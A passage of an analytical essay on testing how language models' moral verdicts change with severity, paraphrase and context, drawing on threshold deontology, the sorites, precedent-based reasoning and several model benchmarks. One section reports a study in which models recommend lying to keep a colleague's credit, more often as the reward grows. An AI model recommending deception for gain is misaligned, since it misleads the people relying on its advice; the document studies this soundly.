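| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
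| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The models scored well on monotonicity. Only five of the 27 pairs of model and scenario scored below 0.9, and every model scored 1 in the spill scenario. But changing the paraphrase at a single level moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict rate by 99 points. That was the largest gap and not a typical one, though eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points at one or more levels.

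Both results can hold because the monotonicity score uses the average over paraphrases. Suppose a model always warns from level 2 upwards under two wordings of the counsellor's case, and from level 4 upwards under the other three. The average warn rates at levels 1 to 5 are then 0, 40, 40, 100 and 100 percent, which is perfectly monotone, but at levels 2 and 3 the verdict depends only on the wording. The average can also hide reversals, because a rise under one wording can offset a fall under another.

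Averaging obscures decisiveness in the same way. In that example, the decisiveness score at level 2 is only 0.04, although repeating any one prompt would give the same answer every time. In the data policy scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time, but an average near one half doesn't establish that, because some of those models may have answered each wording consistently but given different answers to different wordings.

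The upsell case shows the clearest effect of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. It makes sense for the rate to fall without rising again, because a plan that helps the customer for a trivial fee may harm her if it costs half her pension. GPT-5.4's rate fell until level 4 but rose again at level 5. The model may have treated the high price as a sign of a much better plan, though the plan would have to be exceptionally good to justify spending half a pension on it.

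In the data policy scenario, the two highest-scoring models behaved in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details nearly every time, and Kimi K2.6 withheld them in 85 to 90 percent of runs. A model can score well with either policy if it applies it consistently. But Sonnet was too rigid in the resolved versions, where it sometimes insisted on disclosing even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its Pareto viability was 0.43, which means it picked the option everyone favoured in about 72 percent of runs. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored perfectly in the resolved versions but low on the other three measures.

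Libert and colleagues suggest that agents like these are not yet something anyone can meaningfully align. Three scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the researchers leave two explanations open. A model might have an underlying policy that surface wording obscures, or its policy might consist only of its reactions to wording. The upsell curves fit either explanation.

### Whether a close case should get a coin flip

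Level 3 accounts for most of the decisiveness lost in the running example. If the model recommended silence there every time, the score would rise from 0.64 to 0.84. The score also depends on the range the tester picks. Adding five levels, some milder than a bruise and some worse than a single death, would raise it from 0.64 to 0.82 if the model answered consistently at each one, even though the model itself had not changed. Decisiveness scores can be compared only when they cover the same levels, and the rate at each level is more informative than the average.

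Whether a 45 percent warn rate at level 3 counts as a fault is a moral question. The objection is that like cases should be treated alike. Two counsellors who type the same prompt may get opposite advice, so one target may get a warning call while the other doesn't, even though no fact about either target explains the difference.

Coin-flip verdicts have some merit when the reasons on each side are nearly equal, because neither answer is a mistake and a rate near one half reflects the balance. A gradual curve also means that similar cases are treated similarly, since a slightly worse injury makes a warning slightly more likely. A fully decisive model jumps from never warning to always warning between two injuries that hardly differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that some philosophers even defend tossing a fair or weighted coin when someone can save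 either a few people or many but not both.

But people who toss a coin know they are doing so, whereas a counsellor who asks a model gets one answer, usually with confident reasons, and cannot see the odds behind it. Those odds may also shift with the order of the options, which would not happen in a fair lottery. A model can better convey that a case is close by stating this in every run.

Libert and colleagues count consistent deferral as decisive, so a model that always waits for a human scores as well as one that always acts. In the counsellor's case at level 3, deferring would mean advising the counsellor to consult a supervisor today. This seems better than choosing at random, but it has drawbacks. If the client means to act tonight, advice to consult someone tomorrow amounts to advice to stay silent. A model that always defers would also score well while helping nobody. Libert and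 colleagues warn against using their score as a training reward, partly because a model can easily score well through a rigid preference.

Adding deferral gives the model two thresholds, one where it switches from silence to "consult a supervisor" and another where it switches from that to "warn". A critic can ask why each threshold lies exactly where it does.

### Whether any exact cut-off is arbitrary

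Divide the distance between a bruise and death into 1,000 injuries, each barely worse than the one before. An ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, then threatens every possible threshold:

1. The counsellor should keep silent about injury 1, a bruise.
2. If the counsellor should keep silent about one injury, the same is true of the next, because so small a difference cannot matter.
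3. Therefore, the counsellor should keep silent about injury 1,000, death.

Anyone who accepts the first premise and rejects the conclusion must reject the second premise. Rejecting it seems to require a pair of nearly identical injuries where only one justifies a warning.

A boundary map's apparent precision in identifying such a pair comes partly from the definition of a flip. On the logistic curve fitted to the running example, each small step near the threshold would change the warn rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The majority verdict still flips at one of those steps because some step has to take the rate past 50 percent, but nothing else about the model's behaviour changes there.

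Philosophers have argued about the moral question most in connection with deontology, the view that some acts are wrong in themselves even when they would lead to better results. Deontology without exceptions forbids torturing one innocent person to save a million. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a compromise called threshold deontology, which Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) sets out and criticises. This view forbids killing or torturing an innocent person to save two or three others, but permits it once the number of lives saved is large enough. A model that protects the client's confidence until the threatened injury is grave enough has the same kind of threshold.

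The obvious challenge is to explain why the threshold lies at 1,000 lives, say, and not at 900 or 2,000. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, turns the challenge into a formal argument. Terrorists threaten to kill hostages unless someone commits a murder, and the number of hostages rises from one to 400. A threshold deontologist, who thinks the murder wrong at one and permissible at 400, seems committed to four claims:

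1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Nothing justifies picking that number over another.
3. That number marks the difference between acting rightly and acting wrongly.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These cannot all be true. The second claim needs the most support, and Ellis supports it by asking what anyone could weigh. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so there is no common measure on which some number of saved lives equals it. By contrast, a driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart attack patient to hospital breaks a rule that exists to protect life, in order to protect life. People will disagree about exactly when the emergency excuses the speeding, but they know what kind of reason would settle it.

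Some people resist the second claim by appealing to judgement, saying that a wise person weighs everything and sees where the line falls. Ellis replies that judgement needs something to work on, and that the original question was how to do the weighing. One could also say that the exact number exists but nobody knows it. Ellis doesn't really disprove this, and grants that it may not be incoherent, but finds it hard to take seriously because it is difficult to imagine what more anyone could learn about saving 27 people rather than 26 that would settle the matter.

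The most popular reply rejects the first claim by appealing to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Perhaps the murder likewise becomes gradually less wrong as the number of hostages grows, with no last wrong case. This is also a good answer to the sorites paradox, whose second premise looks plausible only because people assume there must be a sharp line if it is false.

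Ellis accepts that wrongness might come in degrees, so there may be no exact number of hostages at which the verdict changes. But Ellis points out that we would still need a reason why the grey area runs from 50 to 60 hostages and not from 7 to 20. With colours, shared usage fixes roughly where red shades into orange. Shared opinion can't do the same for morality, because a person must be able to judge that the whole group is mistaken.

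The remaining reply is that people sometimes need a settled line even if several would do. Legislators use a law's purpose to set a range and then choose a point within it, and nobody thinks a speed limit is illegitimate because a slightly different one would have worked as well. Ellis favours this approach, but it means treating moral requirements as rules with a purpose rather than as prohibitions that hold because of what the act is.

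The counsellor's case suits this reply better than the hostage case does. Confidentiality serves partly to protect people from harm, because clients who trust their counsellor may reveal a violent plan and be talked out of it. The reasons for keeping and for breaking confidentiality then share a purpose, as in the speeding example, and that purpose could justify placing the threshold somewhere around serious injury. It would not distinguish a threshold of 3.07 from one of 3.2, but it doesn't need to. Someone who thinks the promise is binding for its own sake would still face the original objection.

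However, clients and counsellors can plan around a settled line only if it applies in the same way to everyone. A model whose threshold moves by a level or more when someone rephrases the question doesn't provide such a line, so the defence that works for a legislature doesn't work for the model. On this point, the paraphrase gaps that Libert and colleagues found are a stronger objection than any argument about exact numbers.

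People can also exploit sharp thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd result from Alexander: if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may become permissible to pull one more person into danger and then kill an innocent to save them all. This is easier with a language model, because a user who knows where the verdict flips only has to describe the injury as slightly worse.

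Moore writes in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are ad hoc additions with no connection to the theory they rescue. Lawlor observes in *Alternatives to the Threshold Account* (2009) that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, face a similar difficulty if they allow an act that is merely good enough, because they must then justify where "good enough" begins.

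A boundary map may not reveal which ethical theory a model's verdicts fit. Some threshold deontologists let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it would take a graver threat to justify breaking a solemn promise than a casual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in every case, this version may give the same verdict as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to a person's own actions. If so, no set of variants could distinguish the two theories.

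### Lives saved and money lost

The number of lives at stake is one of the few moral dimensions with natural units. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed in nine dilemmas about harm, using seven values from 1:10 to 10:1. They asked six models that accept both text and images whether to act. Each model saw the dilemmas as text, as images containing the text, or as captions it had written from those images.

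With text, most models produced an S-shaped curve. LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10 percent of the time when ten people would die to save one, and 60 percent of the time when one would die to save ten. With images, its rate stayed between 30 and 35 percent at every ratio, so the flip disappeared. Captions gave results close to those for text, which suggests that the extra detail in the pictures was not responsible. Misreading is also unlikely to be the cause, because all six models could transcribe the text in the images almost perfectly. The effect was not universal. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent across formats, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

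Yang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and averaged over different dilemmas, so 60 percent means that the model chose to act in about 60 percent of the scenarios at that ratio. It is not a verdict rate in the sense used for the counsellor's case. A model with a sharp threshold in each dilemma would still produce a smooth curve if the thresholds lay at different ratios, so the curves show how sensitive a model is to the numbers but not how decisive it is in any one case.

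A model can score well on monotonicity and decisiveness and still make bad choices. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, the most extreme of the six models, acted about 10 percent of the time with text but nearly always with images, whatever the ratio, even when ten people would die to save one. Its behaviour with images would score almost perfectly on both measures, because a flat line near 100 percent is both monotone and decisive. Its refusals with text are harder to criticise. A threshold deontologist might well refuse to kill one person to save ten, since most versions of the view set the threshold far higher, and the scale stopped at ten to one.

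Money also has natural units, but it is less clear in which direction a larger amount should move the verdict. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, honesty was the more probable choice about 80 percent of the time, and its probability tended to fall as the cost rose.

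If models recommend honesty steadily less often as the raise at stake grows, their verdicts would pass a test of monotonicity, though it is less clear that they are responding to a moral reason. A lie can be easier to excuse when telling the truth would mean a heavy personal loss, but in this example a larger raise is also a larger reward for taking credit from a colleague. The models may only be recommending whichever option earns more money.

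Asking the models to reason before answering made them recommend honesty more often, so the price at which a verdict flips, if it flips at all, will depend on whether the model reasons first. Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. Paraphrasing the dilemma or sampling a new answer changed many deceptive recommendations to honest ones, but far fewer the reverse. They propose that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal states.

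Some of that imbalance would appear even without such regions. If a model recommends honesty in 80 percent of runs of a dilemma, a second run will reverse a deceptive first answer 80 percent of the time and an honest one only 20 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues got more direct evidence by blending the internal states of two runs that had reached the same recommendation. In Gemma 3 12B, the probability of that recommendation dropped below one half somewhere along the blend for 31 of 192 deceptive pairs and for none of the honest pairs. In a small Qwen model, that probability never dropped below one half for either kind of pair until the researchers added noise.

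## Several dimensions at once

A model can respond sensibly when severity or likelihood changes alone and still go wrong when both change. Suppose it recommends a warning when the client threatens to break someone's bones and is 30 percent likely to do it. It still recommends a warning if the threatened harm rises to a permanent disability, or if the likelihood rises to 60 percent. But when the tester makes both changes at once, the model recommends silence. Monotonicity tests that start from the original case and change one dimension at a time would miss this error because they never combine the two changes.

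A model is a fortiori consistent if, whenever it gives a verdict in one case, it gives the same verdict in every case that is at least as strong for that verdict on every dimension.

### When one verdict forces another

The philosopher John Horty formalised this kind of reasoning in the result model of precedent, an account of when earlier court decisions settle a new case. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, set it out for dimensions. Write G(d) for the value of case G on dimension d, and v ≤ₛ w when the value w favours verdict s at least as much as v does. Then

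G ≤ₛ F if and only if G(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every dimension d.

If the verdict in G was s and G ≤ₛ F, the earlier verdict forces s in F as well.

Suppose the model's verdict is "warn" at severity 3 (broken bones), with a 30 percent chance that the client will act and a firm promise of confidentiality. Its verdict must then also be "warn" at severity 4 (permanent disability) if nothing else changes. By the same rule, a verdict of silence at severity 4 would require silence at severity 3. But if the severity rises to 4 while the chance falls to 20 percent, the original "warn" verdict does not determine the new one. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give such open cases a third value, a question mark, in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*.

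The table shows five illustrative verdicts in the counsellor's case.

| Case | Severity | Chance that the client acts | Promise | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30% | Firm | Warn |
| B | 4 | 30% | Firm | Do not warn |
| C | 4 | 60% | None | Warn |
| D | 2 | 60% | Firm | Do not warn |
| E | 5 | 10% | Firm | Do not warn |

Five cases make ten pairs. In four of them (A and B, A and C, B and C, D and C), one case supports a warning at least as strongly as the other on every dimension. Only A and B violate the rule, because the verdict is to warn in A but to stay silent in B, where the reasons for a warning are stronger. The rule doesn't constrain the other six pairs. For example, the threat in E is graver than in A, but the client is less likely to carry it out, so the rule allows any combination of verdicts on the two.

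Van Woerkom and colleagues count cases instead of pairs. Their consistency percentage is the share of cases whose verdict no other case contradicts, which here is 60 percent, since A and B contradict each other. They applied it to 5,873 records of American defendants, treating whether each person reoffended within two years as the verdict, and found a consistency of 8.1 percent. The measure is sensitive to outliers. The record of one 23-year-old man, who had 11 earlier offences but did not reoffend, contradicted 1,765 others. Consistency rose to 100 percent when the researchers simplified the data and replaced the real outcomes with a simple rule's predictions, so judgements about risk can follow precedent even though people's behaviour doesn't.

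A tester should therefore report violated pairs as well as contradicted cases, along with the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove every violation. In the table that number is one, but the rule doesn't determine whether A or B is the mistake. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) models two ways courts settle such conflicts, by the date of the decision and by the rank of the court that made it. Neither helps with a language model, because its runs all have equal standing.

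Some violations are only noise. If the true warn rates are 48 percent in a case and 52 percent in a stronger one, 100 runs of each will show a violation about one time in ten.

The test also becomes less informative as dimensions are added. With five levels on each dimension, it can compare 67 percent of all pairs of cases on two dimensions, 26 percent on four and 15 percent on five. On a complete grid, though, the tester only has to check neighbouring cells. If a weaker case gets a warning and a stronger one doesn't, the verdict must change from "warn" to "do not warn" at some step between them, and that step is itself a violation. A grid with five dimensions of five levels has 12,500 pairs of neighbouring cells.

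### Decisions that come with reasons

In the result model, a decision is a verdict on the whole case. Horty's reason model adds the court's stated reason, which may include only some of the factors favoring the winning side. The decision then also ranks that reason above everything on the losing side.

Suppose a client's detailed plan and ownership of a gun favour a warning, while the counsellor's promise of confidentiality and the client's progress favour silence. The AI system's verdict is "warn", and its stated reason is the detailed plan. A new case has the detailed plan and the promise, but no gun. The result model leaves the new case open because it lacks the gun, which favoured a warning in the first case. The reason model requires a warning because the plan has already outweighed the promise and the progress together.

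Under Canavotto's definition, a reason V for the winning side outranks a reason U for the losing side after a decision if V includes every factor in the court's stated reason and U includes only factors that were present in the case. If a new case has an additional factor for silence, such as a target who already knows about the threat, the old ranking doesn't cover it, so either verdict is allowed.

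A tester can therefore check a model's explanations against its verdicts. An explanation that the plan was sufficient implies that the model will also recommend a warning in the case without a gun. If it recommends silence instead, the explanation may have left out something that mattered, or the model may have no stable ranking.

Comparing whole cases can still be too strict. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the court treated the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade as a trade secret, although others could easily duplicate it. The defendant in that case had breached a confidence, so a company whose rival had instead bribed an employee could not rely on *Mason* if the whole case had to match. Bench-Capon's *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) therefore compares factors within separate issues, so that the ruling on secrecy applies however the defendant got the information.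 A tester could likewise treat whether the danger is serious enough and whether a warning would help as separate issues.

### What happens when factors become dimensions

The reason model works well when factors are either present or absent, but Horty had difficulty extending it to dimensions. *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2021) illustrates the problem with a tax example. Someone spends 30 months abroad and earns 60 percent of their income there. A court rules that the person's home for tax purposes has changed, reasoning that 12 months abroad is enough. A second person spends 24 months abroad and earns 75 percent of their income there.

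In Horty's 2019 version of the reason model, the first ruling does not settle the second case, even though 24 is more than 12. The second stay lasted no more than 24 months, which counts as a reason against the change. The first court never weighed that reason, because the stay it considered lasted 30 months. A later court can therefore distinguish the precedent whenever the new case is weaker on any dimension, whatever reason the first court gave, so the reason model collapses into the result model. Horty's *Modifying the reason model* calls this surprising and proposes a revision that keeps the two models distinct.

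Prakken considers other repairs. A court could state a minimum on every dimension, say 12 months and 60 percent, which would settle the second case. It could also state a minimum on only some dimensions. If the rule is just 12 months, it forces a change of tax home for someone with 24 months and 50 percent, who is weaker than the first person on both dimensions. That may be too rigid, because a later court could not treat the low income as an exception.

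Rigoni's switching points allow such exceptions, but someone must say in advance which side each value favours. Prakken doubts that this is practical. Most people would agree that a higher share of foreign income favours a change more, but they would not agree on whether 60 percent favours or opposes it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson avoid the problem by using dimensions only to decide which factors apply, and then applying precedent to those factors.

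Stated minimums are the most useful of these for a boundary map. After each "warn", the tester can ask for the mildest injury and the smallest chance of violence at which the model would still recommend a warning, given the same promise, and then compare the answers with the measured flips. If the stated minimum is broken bones but the verdict flips only at permanent disability, the model's stated threshold for breaking confidentiality is lower than its measured one.

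### Building machine ethics on precedent

In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed using the reason model for machine ethics, the attempt to build programs that make ethical decisions. Programmers can write moral rules by hand or have a program learn them from examples, but these approaches lack desirable properties such as scalability or transparency, according to *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024). Canavotto and Horty's alternative copies the common law, in which judges build up rules one decision at a time. In *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto describes the resulting norms as piecemeal, distributed among many decisions and responsive to particular circumstances, and mentions a robot childminder as a possible application.

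In an invented example, a hungry child asks the robot for a biscuit just before dinner. One parent says no because dinner is close, which ranks that reason above the child's hunger. The next day the child asks again at the same time, but has also skipped lunch. The first decision doesn't cover this, so the other parent can decide either way, and the new decision adds to the ranking. The robot can justify each answer by citing a decision and its reason.

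The parents still have to identify the factors and say which side each one favours. An early mistake also spreads, because later decisions have to agree with it.

A rival approach gives reasons numerical weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports accuracy of at least 95 percent under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80 percent when the training data covers only a small share of the possible cases. The method also works with inconsistent training data, which a precedent system cannot use as it stands. But if each reason has the same weight in every case, the method will misjudge cases where a reason's force depends on context.

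### Features that change sides

The a fortiori test has a related weakness, because it assumes that each feature always favours the same side. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample from Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go.

They also show how much a wrong assumption can distort the results. One of their datasets concerns a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. A program applied the rule to thousands of invented applicants without error. But in a version reduced to age, sex, distance and type of patient, consistency was only about 67 percent, and every case in which the rule granted the benefit counted as a violation. Distance has opposite effects for the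 two types of patient, so no single ordering of it is correct. When the researchers went back to the full data, removed the features without a fixed direction and adjusted the rule to match, consistency was 100 percent.

The counsellor's case could contain a similar reversal. A graver threat normally favours warning the target. But if the target is armed and likely to attack the client first if alarmed, a warning is more likely to get someone killed the graver the threat sounds, so severity may favour silence or a call to the police. A violation could mean that the model is inconsistent or that the tester ordered the dimension wrongly, and the tester can't tell which from the count alone.

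### Three arguments against fixed weights

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral considerations have a constant direction and weight. Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons denies that their direction is constant:

1. If a fact had a fixed direction, it would favour the same side whatever else was true.
2. Some facts stop favouring a side, or start favouring the other, when something else changes.
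3. Therefore, facts do not in general have a fixed direction.

In Dancy's best-known example, someone has borrowed a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to her. If the friend stole it from a library, Dancy holds, the borrower has no reason at all to return it to her, not even a weak one outweighed by the library's claim. A fact can also become a reason for the opposite conclusion. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a related puzzle in Derek Parfit's work. Parfit calls inequality a bad feature of a certain outcome, yet denies that it makes the outcome worse when it arises through the mere addition of extra people.

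The main reply is that these examples describe the reason incompletely. Having borrowed a book from its rightful owner might always be a reason to return it. Dancy answers that the lender's ownership allows the borrowing to count as a reason but isn't part of that reason. A tester can act on the reply without settling the dispute, for instance by separating promises given freely from promises made under threat. But nobody can be sure of having listed every such condition, so the reliability of an ordering is limited by the range of cases the tester considered.

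Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacks a common method in ethics, which is to compare two cases that differ in one factor and draw a general conclusion about that factor. James Rachels used it on killing and letting die. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans the same, finds the boy already drowning by accident, and watches. Smith and Jones seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Kagan's objection can be put this way:

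1. A pair of cases shows a factor's effect only in combination with the other facts of that pair.
2. Extending the result to other cases assumes that each factor makes a separate contribution and that the contributions add up.
3. Factors may combine in other ways, for example by multiplying or cancelling one another's effects.
4. Therefore, one pair of cases cannot establish a factor's weight in general.

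In self-defence, killing an attacker may be no worse than letting the attacker die, even if killing is much worse in other situations. A single pair of cases therefore can't show that killing is always worse, or that it never is. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts, such as a disgusting dish made from tasty ingredients.

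Defenders of additivity reply that it explains why competing considerations seem to pull against each other when people deliberate. They can also redescribe the exceptions. For example, an attacker may have lost the usual claim not to be killed, so the factor that makes other killings worse would be absent. This may save additivity, but a tester who varies "killing" in a prompt still needs to know when that factor is absent.

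Frances Kamm's principle of contextual interaction says that a feature can behave differently in different contexts. It is a particular warning against reading too much into equal verdicts:

1. A feature's effect can depend on the features around it.
2. Two cases may therefore get the same verdict because something else in them cancels the feature's usual effect.
3. Therefore, equal verdicts in one context do not show that the feature is irrelevant in others.

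Kamm also writes about killing and letting die. A killer usually takes a life that the victim would have kept without the killer's help. In one case, though, a stranger survives only by being connected to someone else's body, and disconnecting the stranger counts as killing. The stranger loses only a life that depended on that person's help, as people who are left to die normally do. This killing may therefore be no harder to justify than letting the stranger die, but it doesn't follow that killing is never worse.

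A tester who suspects an interaction should name the feature responsible and check what it predicts on a new variant. Otherwise, a critic can object that context could be used to explain away any awkward case. In Kamm's example, the feature is the victim's dependence on the killer's help, which can be used to make predictions about other cases.

These arguments threaten some uses of a boundary map more than others. A test of a fortiori consistency still works when a feature gains or loses force, or stops mattering, because it only requires that the feature never count in the opposite direction. The borrowed book is therefore no problem for the test, but the distance to the hospital is. Estimates of how much a feature matters are more fragile, because an estimate made from one set of cases is wrong for any case where the feature's force is different.

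### A promise that matters more when the harm is severe

An interaction occurs when a feature's effect on the verdict depends on which other features are present. The smallest test for an interaction crosses two values of one feature with two values of another. The warn rates below are illustrative.

| Harm | Warn rate without a promise | Warn rate with a promise | Cost of the promise in points | Cost in log-odds |
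|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 90% | 40% | 50 | 2.60 |

The promise lowers the warn rate by ten times as many percentage points when the harm is severe. That alone is weak evidence of an interaction, because a rate of 10 percent cannot fall by 50 points. Log-odds, defined as ln(r/(1 − r)) for a rate r, avoid this limit because they can fall indefinitely as r approaches zero. The promise still lowers the log-odds about three and a half times as much in the severe row, so the interaction is not an artifact of the percentage scale. If the promise had lowered the log-odds by 0.75 in both rows, the warn rate for severe harm with a promise would have been 81 percent. The actual rate is 40 percent, and the verdict flips.

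A scale stretched to fit these four rates could still make the promise's effect equal in both rows. Log-odds are better justified than such a scale because, when a model answers with a single token and chooses between only two, they are the difference between the two tokens' scores, divided by the temperature. If the promise lowered the warn rate in one row and raised it in the other, no increasing scale could remove that reversal.

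With 100 runs per cell, the promise's effect would differ by 1.86 in log-odds between the two levels of harm, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 3.2. The tester could be fairly confident that the promise matters more when the harm is severe, but could not be confident about how much more.

All four verdicts are a fortiori consistent, because the model warns only where the reasons for warning are strongest, when the harm is severe and there is no promise. An interaction between the two dimensions can therefore be large enough to flip a verdict without violating the a fortiori rule.

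### What changing one fact at a time can miss

Suppose the tester starts from mild harm without a promise and changes one fact at a time. Adding a promise moves the warn rate from 10 to 5 percent, and making the harm severe moves it from 10 to 90. The map shows that severity can flip the verdict and that the promise hardly matters. Another tester starts from severe harm without a promise and finds that adding a promise or making the harm mild flips the verdict, so the promise looks decisive. Both maps are accurate around their own seed case, but neither measures the general weight of a promise.

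The first tester never runs the case that combines severe harm with a promise. Adding the two separate effects in log-odds predicts a warn rate of 81 percent for that case, which is the wrong verdict. The a fortiori rule doesn't settle it either. Compared with the seed case, severe harm strengthens the reason to warn and the promise weakens it, so the verdict doesn't follow from any of the three the tester has collected.

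A map made this way can locate flips around its seed case and show which way each feature pushes the verdict there. It cannot show whether a feature would push the other way in other cases. A reliable change in the warn rate proves that a feature matters in at least one case, but a feature that produces no change may still matter in combination with another.

Crossing every pair of dimensions would reveal interactions between two features but take about nine times as much work, and some interactions may involve three features. Bench-Capon, in *Arguing with Dimensions in Legal Cases*, imagines a hunter who has mortally wounded an animal on someone else's land. The landowner's claim would normally defeat the hunter's, but perhaps not if the animal had no connection with the land and was there by chance. The answer depends on how close the hunter came to catching the animal, who owned the land,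 and the animal's link to it. Bench-Capon leaves open whether arguments like this always reduce to pairs of dimensions.

A check that needs fewer runs is to use the one-at-a-time map to predict the verdicts for a few dozen randomly chosen combinations, and then test those combinations. Where the predictions are wrong, the tester can vary the dimensions involved together, starting with combinations close to a threshold.

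## Flips when relationships, feelings or outcomes change

In the counsellor's case, the verdict should plainly depend on the severity of the threat and not on the client's name. Reasonable people disagree about whether it should depend on other details, such as whether the target is the counsellor's sister, whether the prompt describes the target's fear in detail, or whether a warning would protect other people too. Changing any of these could flip a model's verdict.

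Part of the difficulty is that a variant can either add a moral reason or make an existing one harder to overlook.

| What changes | Variant that adds a reason | Variant that only makes a reason salient |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | The target is the counsellor's sister instead of a stranger | Both versions call the target her sister, and the variant mentions it again |
| Feeling | The target knows about the threat and can't sleep | Both versions say so, and the variant describes one of the nights |
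| Outcome | A warning would also protect the target's children | Both versions say so, and the variant repeats it just before the question |

The first entry is a reason only for someone who thinks loyalty should count. Repeating a reason should change nothing if the model has already given it its proper weight. A flip caused by repetition may still be an improvement, because the model may have overlooked the fact the first time. But a user who mentioned the fact only once would then get the worse verdict.

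### Three changes to 302 dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice to measure how models respond to these three kinds of change. They started with the 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. Each dilemma tests one of ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". They kept only the dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule.

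GPT-4o then wrote up to three variants of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and the third made the beneficiary a relative, a friend or another member of the reader's own group. After a manual review, 302 dilemmas remained, with 269 variants about consequences, 138 about suffering and 178 about relationships. Only 108 dilemmas had all three.

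The variants don't separate the effect of adding a new reason from the effect of making an existing one more salient. In the hostage dilemma described earlier, the clauses about consequences and suffering both add new facts. The relational variant changes "a group of hostages" to "your family", which adds a reason if family ties matter morally, but may also change how many hostages a reader imagines.

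The researchers tested 22 models available in November 2025 with reasoning turned off and collected 60 answers per text. The verdict rate here is the share of answers that break the rule. In the base cases, 19 models had a median rate below one half. Added context made nearly all of them more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The size of the shift depended on the rule. Spelling out the benefit raised the average rate by 10.1 points for killing but by only 0.4 points for cheating. It raised the rate by 12.7 points for breaking a promise, the rule at stake in the counsellor's case, though that figure is based on only 12 dilemmas.

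All three kinds of variant shift the verdict in the same direction, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Some of the shift may therefore come from the extra text, as it did when Shaw and colleagues added irrelevant passages. This is less of a concern for the relational variants, which average 38 words compared with 36 for the base cases. A useful control would apply the same changes to the other side, for example by making the gang's leader a member of the reader's family. A model that weighs reasons should then move towards keeping the rule.

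Turning reasoning on made little difference in the two models checked. Average shifts changed by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's average shift in response to consequences fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

### Why rule-following models were no steadier

A model that usually keeps the rules might be expected to hold firm when a user adds context. To test this, Sauter and Schirmer compared each model's average rate in the variants with its average rate in the base cases and fitted a straight line:

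variant rate = intercept + slope × base rate

| Change | Intercept | Slope | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.86 to 1.28 |
| Suffering | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.02 |
| Relationships | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.04 |

If context affected rule-following models less, models with low base rates of rule-breaking would change less than the others, and the slope would be above one. With a slope of one, every model's rate changes by the same amount, whatever its base rate. All three intervals include one, so a low rate of rule-breaking in the base cases is no evidence that a model will keep to the rules once the context changes.

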